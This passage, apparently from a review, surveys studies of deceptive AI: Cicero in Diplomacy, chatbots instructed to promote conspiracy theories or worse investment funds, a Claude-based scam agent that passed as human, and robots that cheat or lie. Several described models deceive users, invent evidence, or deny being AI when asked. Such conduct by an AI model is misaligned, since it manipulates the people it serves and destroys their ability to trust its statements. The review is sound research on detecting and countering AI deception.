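Candussio and colleagues call their study a pilot. They did not know how familiar the visitors were with chatbots, and people who choose to play a lie-detection game at a science festival are not typical of the public. The 56.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how well the public can spot a lying AI. The study is better evidence that the answers contained usable signs and that these visitors mostly missed them, since that claim does not need a representative sample. It cannot show whether the signs are too subtle for people or the visitors just didn't know what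 to look for. A controlled study could settle this by telling a random half of the players to watch for hedging and counter-questions.

### Avalon and other games of betrayal

In the party game Avalon, a secret Evil team tries to make the group's missions fail, and the other players try to work out who belongs to it. The rules allow players to lie about their roles. *Secret Robot* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, tested how well AI agents could take part in the deception when playing with people. Groups were randomly assigned to one of three conditions, which differed in the number of AI agents on the Evil team. Evil teams that included AI did far worse than all-human ones, and teams of one human and one AI did especially badly.

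The other players may have seen through the AI's lies, but an agent can also lose by voting badly or failing to coordinate with its partner. Poor coordination would help explain why the mixed team struggled.

CBMM's *Friend or foe?* describes DeepRole, an older Avalon program that could not send chat messages and ignored the ones it received. Through its moves alone, it helped human players do better on average than they did with another human as a teammate, whether or not they were on the spies' side. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2026) paired a language model with a separate probabilistic model that estimates each player's likely role. The combined agent won 67% of its games in a controlled study with human players. The Princeton result may therefore depend as much on how its agents were built as on how well people detect machine lies.

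The same problem affects a much larger set of games. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, a developer's account from 2026, reports 605 completed games of So Long Sucker, in which players must form alliances and eventually break them. In each game, one human faced three AI players. The human won 88.4% of the games, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The developer attributes this mainly to the AI players attacking one another, which made up 86% of their attacks. Random targeting would have produced 67%, since two of each AI's three opponents were also AIs. The human could often let the AI players eliminate one another, and so could win without recognising any lies.

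### Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy lets researchers study belief more closely. Seven players control the European powers on the eve of the First World War. They negotiate before each turn and then submit their moves, which don't have to match what they promised. Players need allies to get ahead, but only one can win, so alliances tend to end in betrayal.

In 2020 Denis Peskov and colleagues collected games in which, during play, the sender of each message marked whether it was a lie and the recipient marked whether she suspected it was. Researchers can therefore compare the recipient's suspicions with the sender's own account, which they couldn't do from wins and losses alone.

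*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) used this method to study Cicero, Meta's AI that plays Diplomacy and negotiates in ordinary English. Experienced players filled two to four seats in each of 24 games, and copies of Cicero filled the rest. The researchers told players that a computer was taking part but not which powers it controlled. Most players could identify those powers by the end of the game.

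| Sender | Messages to humans that the recipient suspected | Messages to humans that broke a commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 14.4% | 0.76% |
| Human | 7.1% | 1.5% |

Players suspected Cicero twice as often as they suspected one another, although it seems to have broken its commitments half as often as they did. The commitment figures are rough because they come from software that compared messages with moves. Only about half of the broken commitments it flagged were real, and it missed vague deceptions, such as a false offer of alliance. Cicero did not label its own messages as truthful or deceptive, so nobody knows how many of the suspicions about it were justified. Some players may have doubted it because its messages were inconsistent or odd rather than because it was a machine.

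Human senders did label their lies, so their messages better show how well players could tell lies from other messages. Humans sent one another about 45 lies, and the recipients suspected five of them, or 11%. They also suspected about 7% of the messages that were not lies. A couple of lucky guesses could account for that 4-point gap. In a separate check, experts reviewed 1,868 of the messages that players had received and judged 12 to be lies. Players did somewhat better by this measure, having suspected five of those 12 and 15% of the rest. Twelve lies are too few to support a firm estimate, but both results suggest that most suspicions were false alarms.

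Players also lied to Cicero more often. They marked about 5% of their messages to it (273) as lies, compared with 2% of their messages to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players expected Cicero not to hold a grudge. This resembles the exploitation of cooperative machines described in the previous section, though the rules of Diplomacy allow players to deceive anyone.

Only 10.9% of Cicero's attempts to change a human player's move succeeded, compared with 21.1% of attempts by other humans. Cicero still won 20 of the 24 games, mostly through better tactics. The players' suspicion gave them little protection because Cicero did not need to be believed to win.

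### What a warning can achieve

None of these games included an unwarned comparison group, so they cannot show how much difference the warning made. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) included one, and found that explicit labels slightly lowered people's trust in a flattering chatbot but had limited effect on its influence over them. It did not test whether the labels helped people tell good advice from bad.

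People in these games who knew that deception was possible mostly responded with general suspicion. Diplomacy players doubted the machine more but did not become good at detecting lies, and quiz takers who caught Claude in an error followed it less overall. When people distinguished true statements from false ones well, it was mostly because they already knew the answer. The best evidence that people can do so without prior knowledge comes from RogueAI, where they did only a few points better than guessing.

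General suspicion can still be sensible. In the quiz, half of the steering was false, so a person lost nothing by ignoring it. If Claude had instead steered people towards the truth 90% of the time, and they had responded in the same way, they would have got almost 80% right. A warning that led them to ignore the steering would then have lowered their score by nearly 10 points. Whether such a warning helps therefore depends on how often the system lies, which users usually do not know.

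The models in these studies are also old. Cicero dates from 2022, the version of Claude in the quiz from October 2024, and GPT-4.1 from 2025. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges questioned a consultant that might be arguing for the wrong answer. With AI consultants, the judges were right 87% of the time when the consultant was dishonest and only 74% when it was honest, apparently because the AI argued so badly for false answers. Dishonest human consultants fooled them 40% of the time. In the later quiz, Claude misled people more often than paid humans did. The tasks were too different to measure a trend, but they show that findings about how easily people catch a lying AI can quickly go out of date. A newer model might lie with fewer signs of evasion, or its training might make it refuse to mislead people at all.

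## Misleading AI advisers and attempts to make people wary

People who ask a chatbot about a pension or a new medicine have little reason to suspect that it has instructions to mislead them, unless an answer seems odd. Researchers have put thousands of people in roughly this position, using AI advisers that argued for false claims or bad choices. They have also tried to make people warier by describing the adviser's motives or offering ways to check what it says. These attempts help people tell true advice from false only if they lower belief in false advice more than belief in true advice, and few of the studies measured both.

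### Arguments for and against conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. One participant chose the claim that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour. Participants rated how likely their theory was to be true, from 0 to 100, and only those who answered between 25 and 75 continued. Each then exchanged messages with a language model instructed to argue for or against the theory. In three of the four experiments, the instructions also allowed the model to invent evidence, whichever side it argued.

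Participants knew they were talking to an AI. The consent form said that information in the study might be inaccurate, a much weaker warning than players of hidden-role games receive. The table shows how much participants' belief in the theory changed.

| Model | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against the theory | False claims when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
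| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to argue accurately | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

Another language model estimated the percentages of false claims by checking the claims through web searches. By the same kind of check, 91% of the theories themselves were false, so a model that argued for one was usually misleading the participant. Without the instruction to argue accurately, GPT-4o misled people about as effectively as it informed them. Among the newer models, Claude was somewhat better at promoting theories and Gemini at debunking them.

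In the persuasion quiz described in the previous section, people's existing knowledge gave them some protection against attempts to steer them toward wrong answers. Costello and colleagues selected people who were undecided, so their participants had less of this protection. Their results may not apply to people who firmly accept or reject a theory.

The truth had one advantage that the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of participants who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Promoting a theory persuaded many people that it might be true, while debunking persuaded a smaller number to abandon it almost entirely.

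People were also more cautious about what they would repeat. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the share who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for it, that share rose by less than nine points, just short of statistical significance. The posts were hypothetical, but the contrast suggests that people want more assurance before endorsing a claim publicly than before starting to believe it privately, which may protect their friends more than themselves.

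### Trust in an AI that misleads

Arguing for a false theory did not damage the AI's reputation. In the first experiment, agreement with the statement "I generally trust AI technologies like ChatGPT" rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among participants who heard arguments for their theory, and by 0.37 among those who heard arguments against it. The first group also reported learning more new information, and rated the AI's arguments as stronger and its manner as more collaborative. Both groups rated it as about equally unbiased.

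Costello and colleagues suggest that the debunking AI gained less trust because it contradicted participants, who had chosen theories they found partly credible. The difference in trust was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation, and only marginal in the second experiment. The paper is also inconsistent. According to its abstract and discussion, trust rose more among the misled, but the debunking AI had the advantage in an analysis that pooled conversations from all four experiments. The safer conclusion is that misleading people did not reduce their trust. Participants rated their trust before learning what the AI had been doing, so the ratings do not measure tolerance of an AI that people know has deceived them.

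People who trusted AI more at the start moved further in whichever direction the model argued, while frequent users of AI moved less. If trust causes the difference, a campaign that lowered trust in AI would reduce the influence of good arguments as well as bad ones. But the experiments did not vary people's initial trust, so the difference may come from other ways in which trusting people differ from the rest.

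An AI can also persuade people by giving reasons. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 1,192 people judge whether 20 news headlines or trivia statements were true. After each judgement, participants saw an AI's verdict and could revise their answer. Some saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw an explanation from GPT-3, an early language model. About half of the explanations defended the wrong verdict, and participants learned this only at the end.

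Deceptive AI explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones. They also increased belief in false headlines and doubt about true ones more than false verdicts given without an explanation. Neither lower trust in the AI nor a higher score on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind reliably protected people.

These explanations were better than GPT-3's typical output, because the researchers generated several for each statement and filtered them for quality. Some of the labels may also be wrong. The paper gives "The black box in a plane is black" as an example of a true trivia statement, and it labels an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange. If other trivia items had the same problem, some "deceptive" explanations may have persuaded people because they were correct, though this would not affect the results for headlines.

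Participants gave less weight to explanations that did not logically support the verdict. Danry and colleagues therefore recommend teaching people to recognise invalid arguments. That would help people reject false claims backed by invalid arguments. But people who checked only the logic would also reject honest advice that was badly argued, and would still accept lies that followed logically from invented facts.

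### A chatbot posing as a friend

In a romance-baiting scam, a criminal befriends or courts someone online for weeks, then persuades them to make a fraudulent cryptocurrency investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders from such operations, most of them trafficking survivors whom the gangs had forced to work. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily, mostly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. The researchers then tested whether an AI could handle the whole trust-building stage by itself.

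Twenty-two people, recruited mainly through a university, exchanged WhatsApp messages for seven days with two partners they believed were human. One was a person the researchers had trained for six hours in scammers' methods, and the other was an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and instructed to deny being an AI. The agent split its messages into short bursts, added typing errors and waited before replying. Conversations stayed platonic, and nobody invested money. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

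Ten of the 22 participants installed the app the AI suggested, and four installed the one the human suggested. Participants also gave the AI higher scores for emotional trust and felt more connected to it. They rated it higher on reliability too, but that difference was not statistically significant.

One likely reason is attention, since participants sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to the AI, and one called it "a very good listener". The human partners did the experiment as part of their ordinary jobs, and a practised scammer might have done better. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the human recommended a puzzle, so some of the six-person difference in installations could reflect which app people wanted.

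Participants thought they were talking to a person, so the study does not show that they would trust a chatbot more than a human if they knew which was which. The main deception was that the chatbot passed as human. Some participants briefly suspected that it was a machine, usually because it seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided that it was human. One asked their partner whether he was using AI to answer, and believed his reply that he was typing between work projects. This fits truth-default theory and suggests that a plausible excuse can restore the presumption of honesty.

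When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. Guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, so the conversations must have contained usable signs, and participants may have needed only a reason to compare their partners. Gressel and colleagues attribute the result to hindsight bias, the tendency to feel after the event that one had known all along. That might explain why participants felt they had known, but not why they were right. A specific warning that one partner was a machine might therefore have exposed this lie, though it would be less useful to someone who already knows that her adviser is an AI and wants to know whether its advice is sound.

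### Controlling and correcting the AI

In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o that it must use accurate and truthful arguments, even when its task was to promote a conspiracy theory. This instruction reduced the model's effect when raising belief from 11.9 points to 4.6, but hardly changed its effect when lowering belief.

Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory as it was supposed to. It often ended up arguing against the theory once it began to present accurate facts. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of its previous effect.

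Accurate statements can mislead when someone selects and arranges them to do so. In the first two experiments, even the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by about 11 points. A listener who checked each statement separately could miss the deception.

GPT-5.2 went further without any instruction to be truthful. When asked to promote conspiracy theories, it argued against them in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%, so belief fell by 14 points on average. Whoever deploys a chatbot usually writes its instructions, so a dishonest company can leave out the instruction to be accurate. A disposition that the developer has trained into the model is harder to remove, though the first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that researchers had retrained to refuse less.

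The experiments also tested a correction. After the AI had misled participants, they read that it might have used false or fabricated information. They then talked to another copy of GPT-4o, which rebutted the first copy's false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to almost six points below where it had started.

In the fourth experiment, participants who had heard arguments against their theory also received a corrective conversation. Their belief stayed low, even though corrections reversed the effect of misleading arguments. This is some evidence that people had not simply agreed with whichever chatbot spoke last or overreacted to the news that they had been tricked.

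However, the conditions were ideal for a correction. It came within minutes, and participants had to acknowledge that they had probably encountered false claims. The correcting model could also read the whole earlier conversation, including the secret instructions to mislead. Someone who uses a deceptive chatbot at home has no transcript that includes such instructions, and may never learn that they need a correction.

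### Telling people about the adviser's motives

If people believe a misleading AI because they assume it means well, a warning about its motives might help. Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 310 people, who all talked to the same chatbot. Beforehand, the researchers told some that it had caring motives, some that it had no motives and some that it was manipulative. Fewer than half of those told it was manipulative believed it, so for the rest the warning failed before it could affect how they treated the advice. The experiment did not compare true advice with false, so it cannot show whether the people who accepted the warning became better at telling the two apart or just more suspicious.

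Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested a more concrete disclosure and measured how it affected responses to both good and bad advice. Participants decided how much to contribute to a savings plan, then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. One fund charged a small commission on each contribution and took 9% of the final sum, while the other charged three times the commission but took only 3% of the final sum (Evidence Investor, *When AI financial advice misleads by design*, 2026).

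Which fund was better depended on the size of the contribution. If the commissions were £1 and £3, the first fund would invest £19 of a £20 contribution and pay out 91% of what that grew to, while the second would invest £17 and pay out 97%. If the index stayed flat, the saver would get £17.29 from the first fund and £16.49 from the second. With a £50 contribution, she would get £44.59 from the first and £45.59 from the second. The two funds pay the same at a contribution of about £33. Growth multiplies both results equally, so the better fund for a given contribution is better whatever the index does, and neither taste nor appetite for risk could justify choosing the other.

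Without advice, 64% of participants chose the better of two funds. Others could consult a chatbot built on GPT-5 mini, which promoted one of the funds at random and had instructions to do so subtly and never admit it. In this group, 87% chose the better fund when the chatbot promoted it, but only 34% did when it promoted the worse one. The same model had picked the better fund in 99% of 1,000 neutral test runs, so the bad advice was not a mistake.

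The good advice multiplied the odds of a correct choice by nearly four, and the bad advice divided them by about three and a half. As in the conspiracy experiments, persuasion worked about equally well in either direction. On these figures, people would choose better with the chatbot than with no advice as long as it promoted the worse fund less than about 45% of the time.

In a further version, the researchers introduced the chatbot as the assistant of the investor's bank. They also told investors that another participant, who played the bank, would earn money depending on which fund the investor chose. When this chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35% of investors chose correctly, almost the same share as before, and its good advice was no less effective. Cheap-talk theory would predict that the disclosure would make investors doubt the advice more.

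Investors received the bank's name and the disclosure of its stake together, so a reassuring name could have offset some suspicion. They also could not tell from the disclosure whether the fund the bank favoured was the worse one. Still, Greubel and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2026 study by Salvi and colleagues, in which chatbots persuaded people to select sponsored products and clearly disclosing the sponsorship did not significantly reduce the effect.

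Paid human advisers had less influence than the chatbot. Investors knew that these advisers were earning a commission, and 49% chose the better fund when the advisers promoted the worse one. People who worked as financial advisers came closer to the chatbot's influence but did not match it. The researchers tentatively attribute the chatbot's greater influence to better arguments, because its transcripts scored higher for persuasiveness. But GPT-5 mini both gave the chatbot's advice and scored the transcripts, so it may have favoured its own style.

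In a University of Bayreuth press release (2026), Herweg concludes that transparency is not enough and that providers should have to align AI advice with customers' interests and submit it to audits. The experiment supports the claim about transparency better than it supports these requirements, which it did not test.

### Liking the adviser and following it

A warning that makes people dislike AI advice may not weaken the advice's influence. Investment experiments at City St George's, University of London, reported in November 2026 and involving more than 1,250 people, found that disliking AI advice did not reduce its effect on participants. This finding concerns the advice's overall influence and does not show whether people who disliked it were more likely to reject bad recommendations than good ones.

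*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) found almost the reverse. Participants decided on a donation after discussing it with a chatbot or another person, or after receiving no advice. They judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. Donations did not differ across the three groups. People may have firmer views on how much to give away than on which investment to choose.

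These experiments give two reasons to be careful with interventions whose only measured result is a change in how people rate an AI. The AI's advice may still influence people who have lowered their rating of it, and people who rate the AI highly may ignore its advice.

### Giving people a way to check

A designer can make an adviser's claims easier to check instead of describing its motives. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a test of this approach by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. Their 477 participants thought they were helping to try out a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent the assistant one question from a prepared list and received false information in reply. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

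Participants found the assistant more credible when the researchers made it more conversational. One explanation is that a conversational answer seems tailored to the person who asked, which made people less inclined to hold the usual prejudices against machines. The assistant's manner was not evidence of whether ginger cures cancer, so it should not have affected their judgement.

Participants also saw one of four designs. One had no verification option, and another had only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. A third had a button that participants could press to see whether evidence supported the answer, and the fourth required them to press it before continuing. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who pressed a button. Nearly half of participants checked the information when they had the option.

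When pressing the button was voluntary, the people who pressed it may have been those who already doubted the answer, so their lower trust could have partly caused them to check. The compulsory button avoids this problem, but McVerry gives no separate result for it. A more basic limitation is that the assistant's information was always false, so a button that made people doubt everything would have looked as successful as one that helped them catch errors.

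In principle, a verification tool could do better than a warning icon, because it can return different results for true and false claims, while the icon looks the same beside both. Showing that people benefit from this difference would require a group who asked the same questions and received correct answers.

Money can also make people more careful. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people could decline to answer difficult questions, which were designed so that the AI's advice would be wrong. With AI available, participants almost stopped declining. They were right only about a third as often as people without AI, but nearly twice as confident.

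When the researchers rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, participants consulted and followed the AI less. They were more accurate and declined more questions, though still far fewer than people who had no AI. Because the advice was always wrong, following it less was bound to improve accuracy. The AI was mistaken rather than deceptive, but its users faced the same problem of deciding whether to believe it.

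A user might also try questioning the AI itself. Gressel and colleagues instructed three models to pose as a human, then asked each one five direct questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. None of the 300 answers admitted the truth. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. But a user who suspects the AI of lying learns little from a denial, since an honest human would give the same answer.

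### Less belief in false advice, or in all advice

The table compares the attempts by their effects on false or misleading advice and on sound advice.

| Intervention | Influence of false or misleading advice | Influence of sound advice |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to argue accurately | Fell by about 60% | Little change |
| Correcting false claims straight afterwards | Reversed | Preserved |
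| Disclosing a bank's financial interest | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Saying that the chatbot is manipulative | Not measured | Not measured |
| Offering a way to verify health claims | Trust fell among people who used it | Not measured |
| Paying people for accuracy | Fell | Not measured |

Only the first two interventions have been shown to reduce the influence of false advice without reducing the influence of sound advice. The instruction changed what the model argued, and the correction explained what was wrong with particular false claims, so neither relied on people to spot lies themselves. By contrast, a notice that a bank has an interest in what its chatbot recommends applies equally to every recommendation. An investor who takes the notice seriously still has to judge for herself whether a particular recommendation is good, even though she wanted help with that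 judgment.

Verification may belong with the successful interventions, since it can also give people information about a particular claim. Marcoccia and colleagues' payments may also have led people to think harder about each answer instead of just avoiding the AI. Both experiments could have tested this by adding participants who received correct advice. If those participants also stopped believing the advice, the intervention would have replaced the error of trusting false advice with the error of rejecting correct advice.

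## Robots that cheat or lie and are found out

In the adviser experiments, people usually learned only at the end that the AI had misled them, after they had rated it. Robotics researchers have had robots cheat, break promises or give false warnings in ways that people notice, then recorded what people thought of the robot and sometimes how they treated it.

### Cheating as a sign of intention

In 2010 Short, Hart and colleagues at Yale had a humanoid robot play 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors. It played fairly with some participants. With others, it falsely announced in three rounds that it had won, and with a third group it also changed its hand to the winning gesture. According to Hart's lecture slides, *CS 309 Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*, participants took the false announcement for a malfunction and the changed gesture for cheating. Those who saw the gesture change also became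 more engaged and were readier to treat the robot as an agent with its own aims. A faulty program could easily announce the wrong winner, but changing the gesture looked like something only a player who wanted to win would do.

Participants' reactions also depended on whom the cheating hurt. *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2015 experiment by Litoiu and colleagues in which the robot changed its gesture to win, lose or tie. Participants were more likely to see the robot as an agent when it cheated to win. Litoiu and colleagues took this as evidence that people have an evolved "cheating detector". A simpler explanation is that people tend to blame bad outcomes on somebody else, and cheating to win hurt participants most.

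Yasuda and colleagues tested whether any rude behaviour, not just cheating, makes a robot seem like an agent. Eighty people each played 30 rounds, and in two of them the robot cheated, swore, insulted the participant's play or paused to stretch its hand. Swearing and insults mostly amused people, while cheating provoked more anger, confusion and surprise. On average, participants spoke 35% of their words in the two rounds when the robot cheated, compared with 15% for insults, 10% for swearing and 7% for stretching. Two rounds out of 30 is about 7%, so stretching had no visible effect on how much people talked.

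In written answers afterwards, people whose robot had cheated attributed beliefs, intentions or desires to it more often than people whose robot had stretched, but not significantly more often than people whose robot had sworn or insulted them. With only 20 people in each group, the experiment does not settle whether cheating has a greater effect than swearing or insults.

People can credit a robot with intentions without trusting it. In *Smart Human, Smarter Robot*, Ullman, Leite and colleagues (2014) showed 179 people two videos of the board game Battleship. In one video a player followed the rules, and in the other the player moved a ship out of the line of fire and called the shot a miss. The player was a human for some participants and a robot for others.

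| Average rating (1 to 7) | Honest human | Cheating human | Honest robot | Cheating robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 5.4 | 1.9 | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| Intelligence | 4.7 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Intentionality | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

Viewers lost almost as much trust in the robot when it cheated as they did in the human. But cheating made the robot seem slightly more intelligent and the human slightly less, perhaps because people expect less of robots and found the trick surprisingly clever. The viewers had nothing at stake, which may have made the trick easier to admire.

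### Betrayal by a desk lamp

People react more strongly when a robot's falsehood makes them lose something. Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* describes an experiment in which a robot called Robovie misreported how many items students had found in a scavenger hunt, which cost them a $20 prize. Most argued with it, and some accused it of lying or cheating. About 65% of the 40 students held it at least somewhat morally accountable, though less than they would a human. Like the false announcement in rock-paper-scissors, Robovie's count could have been a malfunction, but losing a prize gives people more reason to look for someone to blame.

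In *Scammed By Robots*, Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel (2025) provoked a similar reaction with two robots that looked like desk lamps and could not speak. Each of 48 people bet chocolate coins on which of three face-down cards was the ace. A "Dealer" robot shuffled the cards and played against the participant, while an "Advisor" robot pressed a button to recommend a card. For half of the participants, the advice was right in all ten rounds. For the others, it was wrong only in the last round, which was double or nothing, so they lost everything they had won. The two robots then turned to each other and made the same cheerful movement.

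The robot Advisor used the tactic from Ettinger and Jehiel's deception game, in which a sender tells the truth until the round that matters, then lies. Of the 24 people who received the bad advice, 18 talked about the robots' intentions in interviews. Sixteen of those said the Advisor had conspired with the Dealer to deceive them, and two called the bad advice a mistake. One participant said, "I trusted him. I listened to him."

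These interviews show that people can feel betrayed by a very simple machine. If they do not foresee this feeling, it cannot influence their decision to trust, so betrayal aversion could still lead them to trust machines more than people.

The participants who lost also held more negative attitudes towards robots in general. In the interviews, 15 of the 20 who discussed this were negative, compared with one of 22 in the group that received only good advice. But that group also won throughout, so the difference could come from losing as well as from suspecting a conspiracy. A third group that received the same bad advice without the celebration would have helped to separate the two. Participants also answered while still upset, and Heimann Saadon and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may be temporary.

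### Deceptions that people enjoy

A robot can also deceive people to entertain them. Vazquez, May and colleagues (2011), in *A Deceptive Robot Referee in a Multiplayer Gaming Environment*, used a robot that announced each round's winner and secretly evened out the wins, hoping people would play longer and with more interest. The deception depended on players believing that the robot could perceive the game better than they could. When the researchers revealed it, some players approved, while others lost interest, mostly because they thought it was unfair. Participants accepted lying by this robot more than lying by robots in general. They knew what this robot had lied about and why, but the general question specified neither.

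In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025) measured both enjoyment and trust. Their robot arm copied Turkish ice-cream sellers, who hold out a cone on a long rod and pull it away as the customer reaches for it. The arm held an imitation cone on a 55-centimetre rod and could dodge a hand in five ways. Each of the 90 participants experienced both a plain handover and one with tricks, in random order, and nobody had told them to expect tricks.

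The table shows how the tricks changed participants' ratings. The effect size is partial eta squared, where 0.06 counts as medium and 0.14 as large.

| Rating | Effect of the tricks | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Rose | 0.45 |
| Engagement | Rose | 0.42 |
| Robot's competence | Rose | 0.06 |
| Reliability | Fell | 0.50 |
| Transparency | Fell | 0.36 |
| Benevolence | Fell | 0.27 |
| Ethics | Fell | 0.15 |
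| Perceived safety | Fell | 0.50 |

The changes in pleasure and reliability were large enough that many people must have both enjoyed the tricks and found the robot less reliable. These reactions are consistent, because someone who has just watched a robot pull a cone away several times has good reason to think it may do so again, however much fun she had. Tolerating a deception, or even enjoying it, is therefore poor evidence of trusting the deceiver.

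The trade-off was much the same whether the tricks were short or long. The price people said they would pay for an ice cream did not differ overall between the handover with tricks and the plain one. Participants given the longest tricks said they would pay $9.87 after the tricks and $4.59 after the plain handover, but the answers varied so widely that Kim and colleagues advise caution.

Deception may not explain all of the lost trust, because the robot also swung a rod quickly near people's hands and failed to give them what they reached for. Either could lower ratings of safety and reliability. A condition in which the robot waved the cone about without pretending to offer it would show how much the pretence added. The participants also met each version only once, so the experiment cannot show whether people would tire of the joke.

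### An apology that leaves out the lie

A robot might also lie for a person's own good. In *Lying About Lying* (2023), Kantwon Rogers, Reiden Webber and Ayanna Howard tested how it should apologise afterwards. They recruited 341 people online and 20 in person for a simulation of driving a friend to hospital, in which the friend would die if the journey took too long. A robot assistant warned that it had detected police ahead and advised keeping to the 20-mile-per-hour limit. At the hospital, participants learned that there had been no police. The simulation then had them ask the assistant why it had given false information, and the assistant gave one of five replies.

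| Type of reply | What the assistant said | Admitted deception |
|---|---|---|
| Basic apology | It was sorry for deceiving the participant | Yes |
| Emotional apology | It was deeply sorry and asked for forgiveness | Yes |
| Apology with explanation | It had feared reckless driving and thought deception the best way to prevent it | Yes |
| Apology without admission | "I am sorry" | No |
| No apology | The participant had arrived | No |

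Participants filled in a trust questionnaire before the drive and another after the reply. None of the replies brought trust back to its original level. The bare "I am sorry", which did not admit the deception, repaired trust best. Among the three apologies that admitted it, the one with an explanation did best.

All the participants knew that the warning was false, but only those whose robot admitted lying knew that it was deliberate. The others could suppose that a sensor had failed, much as the rock-paper-scissors players took a false announcement for a malfunction. Rogers and colleagues found the result worrying because an apology without an admission takes advantage of people's assumption that false information from a robot is an error.

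People, too, gain from not admitting dishonesty. *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019) describes an earlier experiment in which participants played managers hiring an accountant accused of filing a false tax return. When the candidate was accused of not knowing the tax code, participants trusted him more if he apologised than if he denied it. When he was accused of misfiling deliberately, they trusted him more if he denied it. An apology confirms the accusation, which does more damage when the accusation is dishonesty, because a single dishonest act is strong evidence of poor integrity, whereas competent people often make mistakes.

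Given this result, a rise in trust ratings is a doubtful measure of whether trust has been repaired. Every participant in the driving simulation heard the same lie from the same assistant. If the assistant was equally likely to lie again whatever it said at the hospital, it deserved the same trust from every group. Participants who heard the bare apology trusted it more because they knew less about it, so their trust was probably worse calibrated. A company that chose its robot's apologies by their effect on ratings could deceive its customers a second time. The apology with an explanation is arguably a better way to repair trust, because people learn from it when the robot is likely to lie and can better judge its next warning.

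Researchers could separate forgiveness from ignorance by telling all participants, before the robot apologised, that it had lied on purpose. They could also test whether participants can tell true warnings from false ones by having the robot give more of both and recording which ones people followed.

*RoboLeaks* (Esposito, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving robots seemingly unintentional signs of lying, like those people are thought to show, so that a lie is visible as the robot tells it. It also proposes testing the idea in a problem-solving game with students. These signs would help only if robots did not show them when telling the truth, and a designer who wanted a lie to succeed could leave them out.

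### Retaliation for a broken promise

Sebo and colleagues recorded both how people treated a robot after it let them down and how they rated it. Their 82 participants played a ten-round tablet game against a small humanoid robot, scoring points by shooting asteroids. At set times, one player received a special power that could either blast every asteroid on the screen or freeze the opponent for 15 seconds. Participants earned about 90 points on average by blasting and about 58 by freezing, so the main reason to freeze was to annoy the other player.

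The robot promised not to freeze the participant but did so in the third round. It exclaimed to half of the participants that it had hit the wrong button, and celebrated with the others, saying, "Yes! You're immobilized!" After the round, it either apologised or denied having pressed the button. When participants could freeze the robot in the next round, they were more likely to do so if it had celebrated than if it had claimed a mistake, and more likely if it had denied the act than if it had apologised.

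Many of these participants seem to have given up points to punish the robot, as people do with human liars. A competitive player might also freeze an opponent to stop it from scoring, but that motive was present in every group, so it cannot explain the differences between them.

Denial helped the accountant but hurt the robot, probably because the managers had only an accusation to go on, while the players had just watched the robot break its promise, and some had heard it celebrate. Denying a lie may therefore protect trust only while the other person lacks proof. In the driving simulation, the participants had proof that the warning was false but not that the assistant had meant to deceive them.

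### Recovery from lies and from mistakes

Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow found in a repeated trust game that trust in another person recovers less fully when that person has lied as well as behaved selfishly. If the same is true of machines, people should forgive a robot's honest mistakes more completely than its lies. The studies of mistakes give this idea only limited support, because trust often fails to recover after mistakes too.

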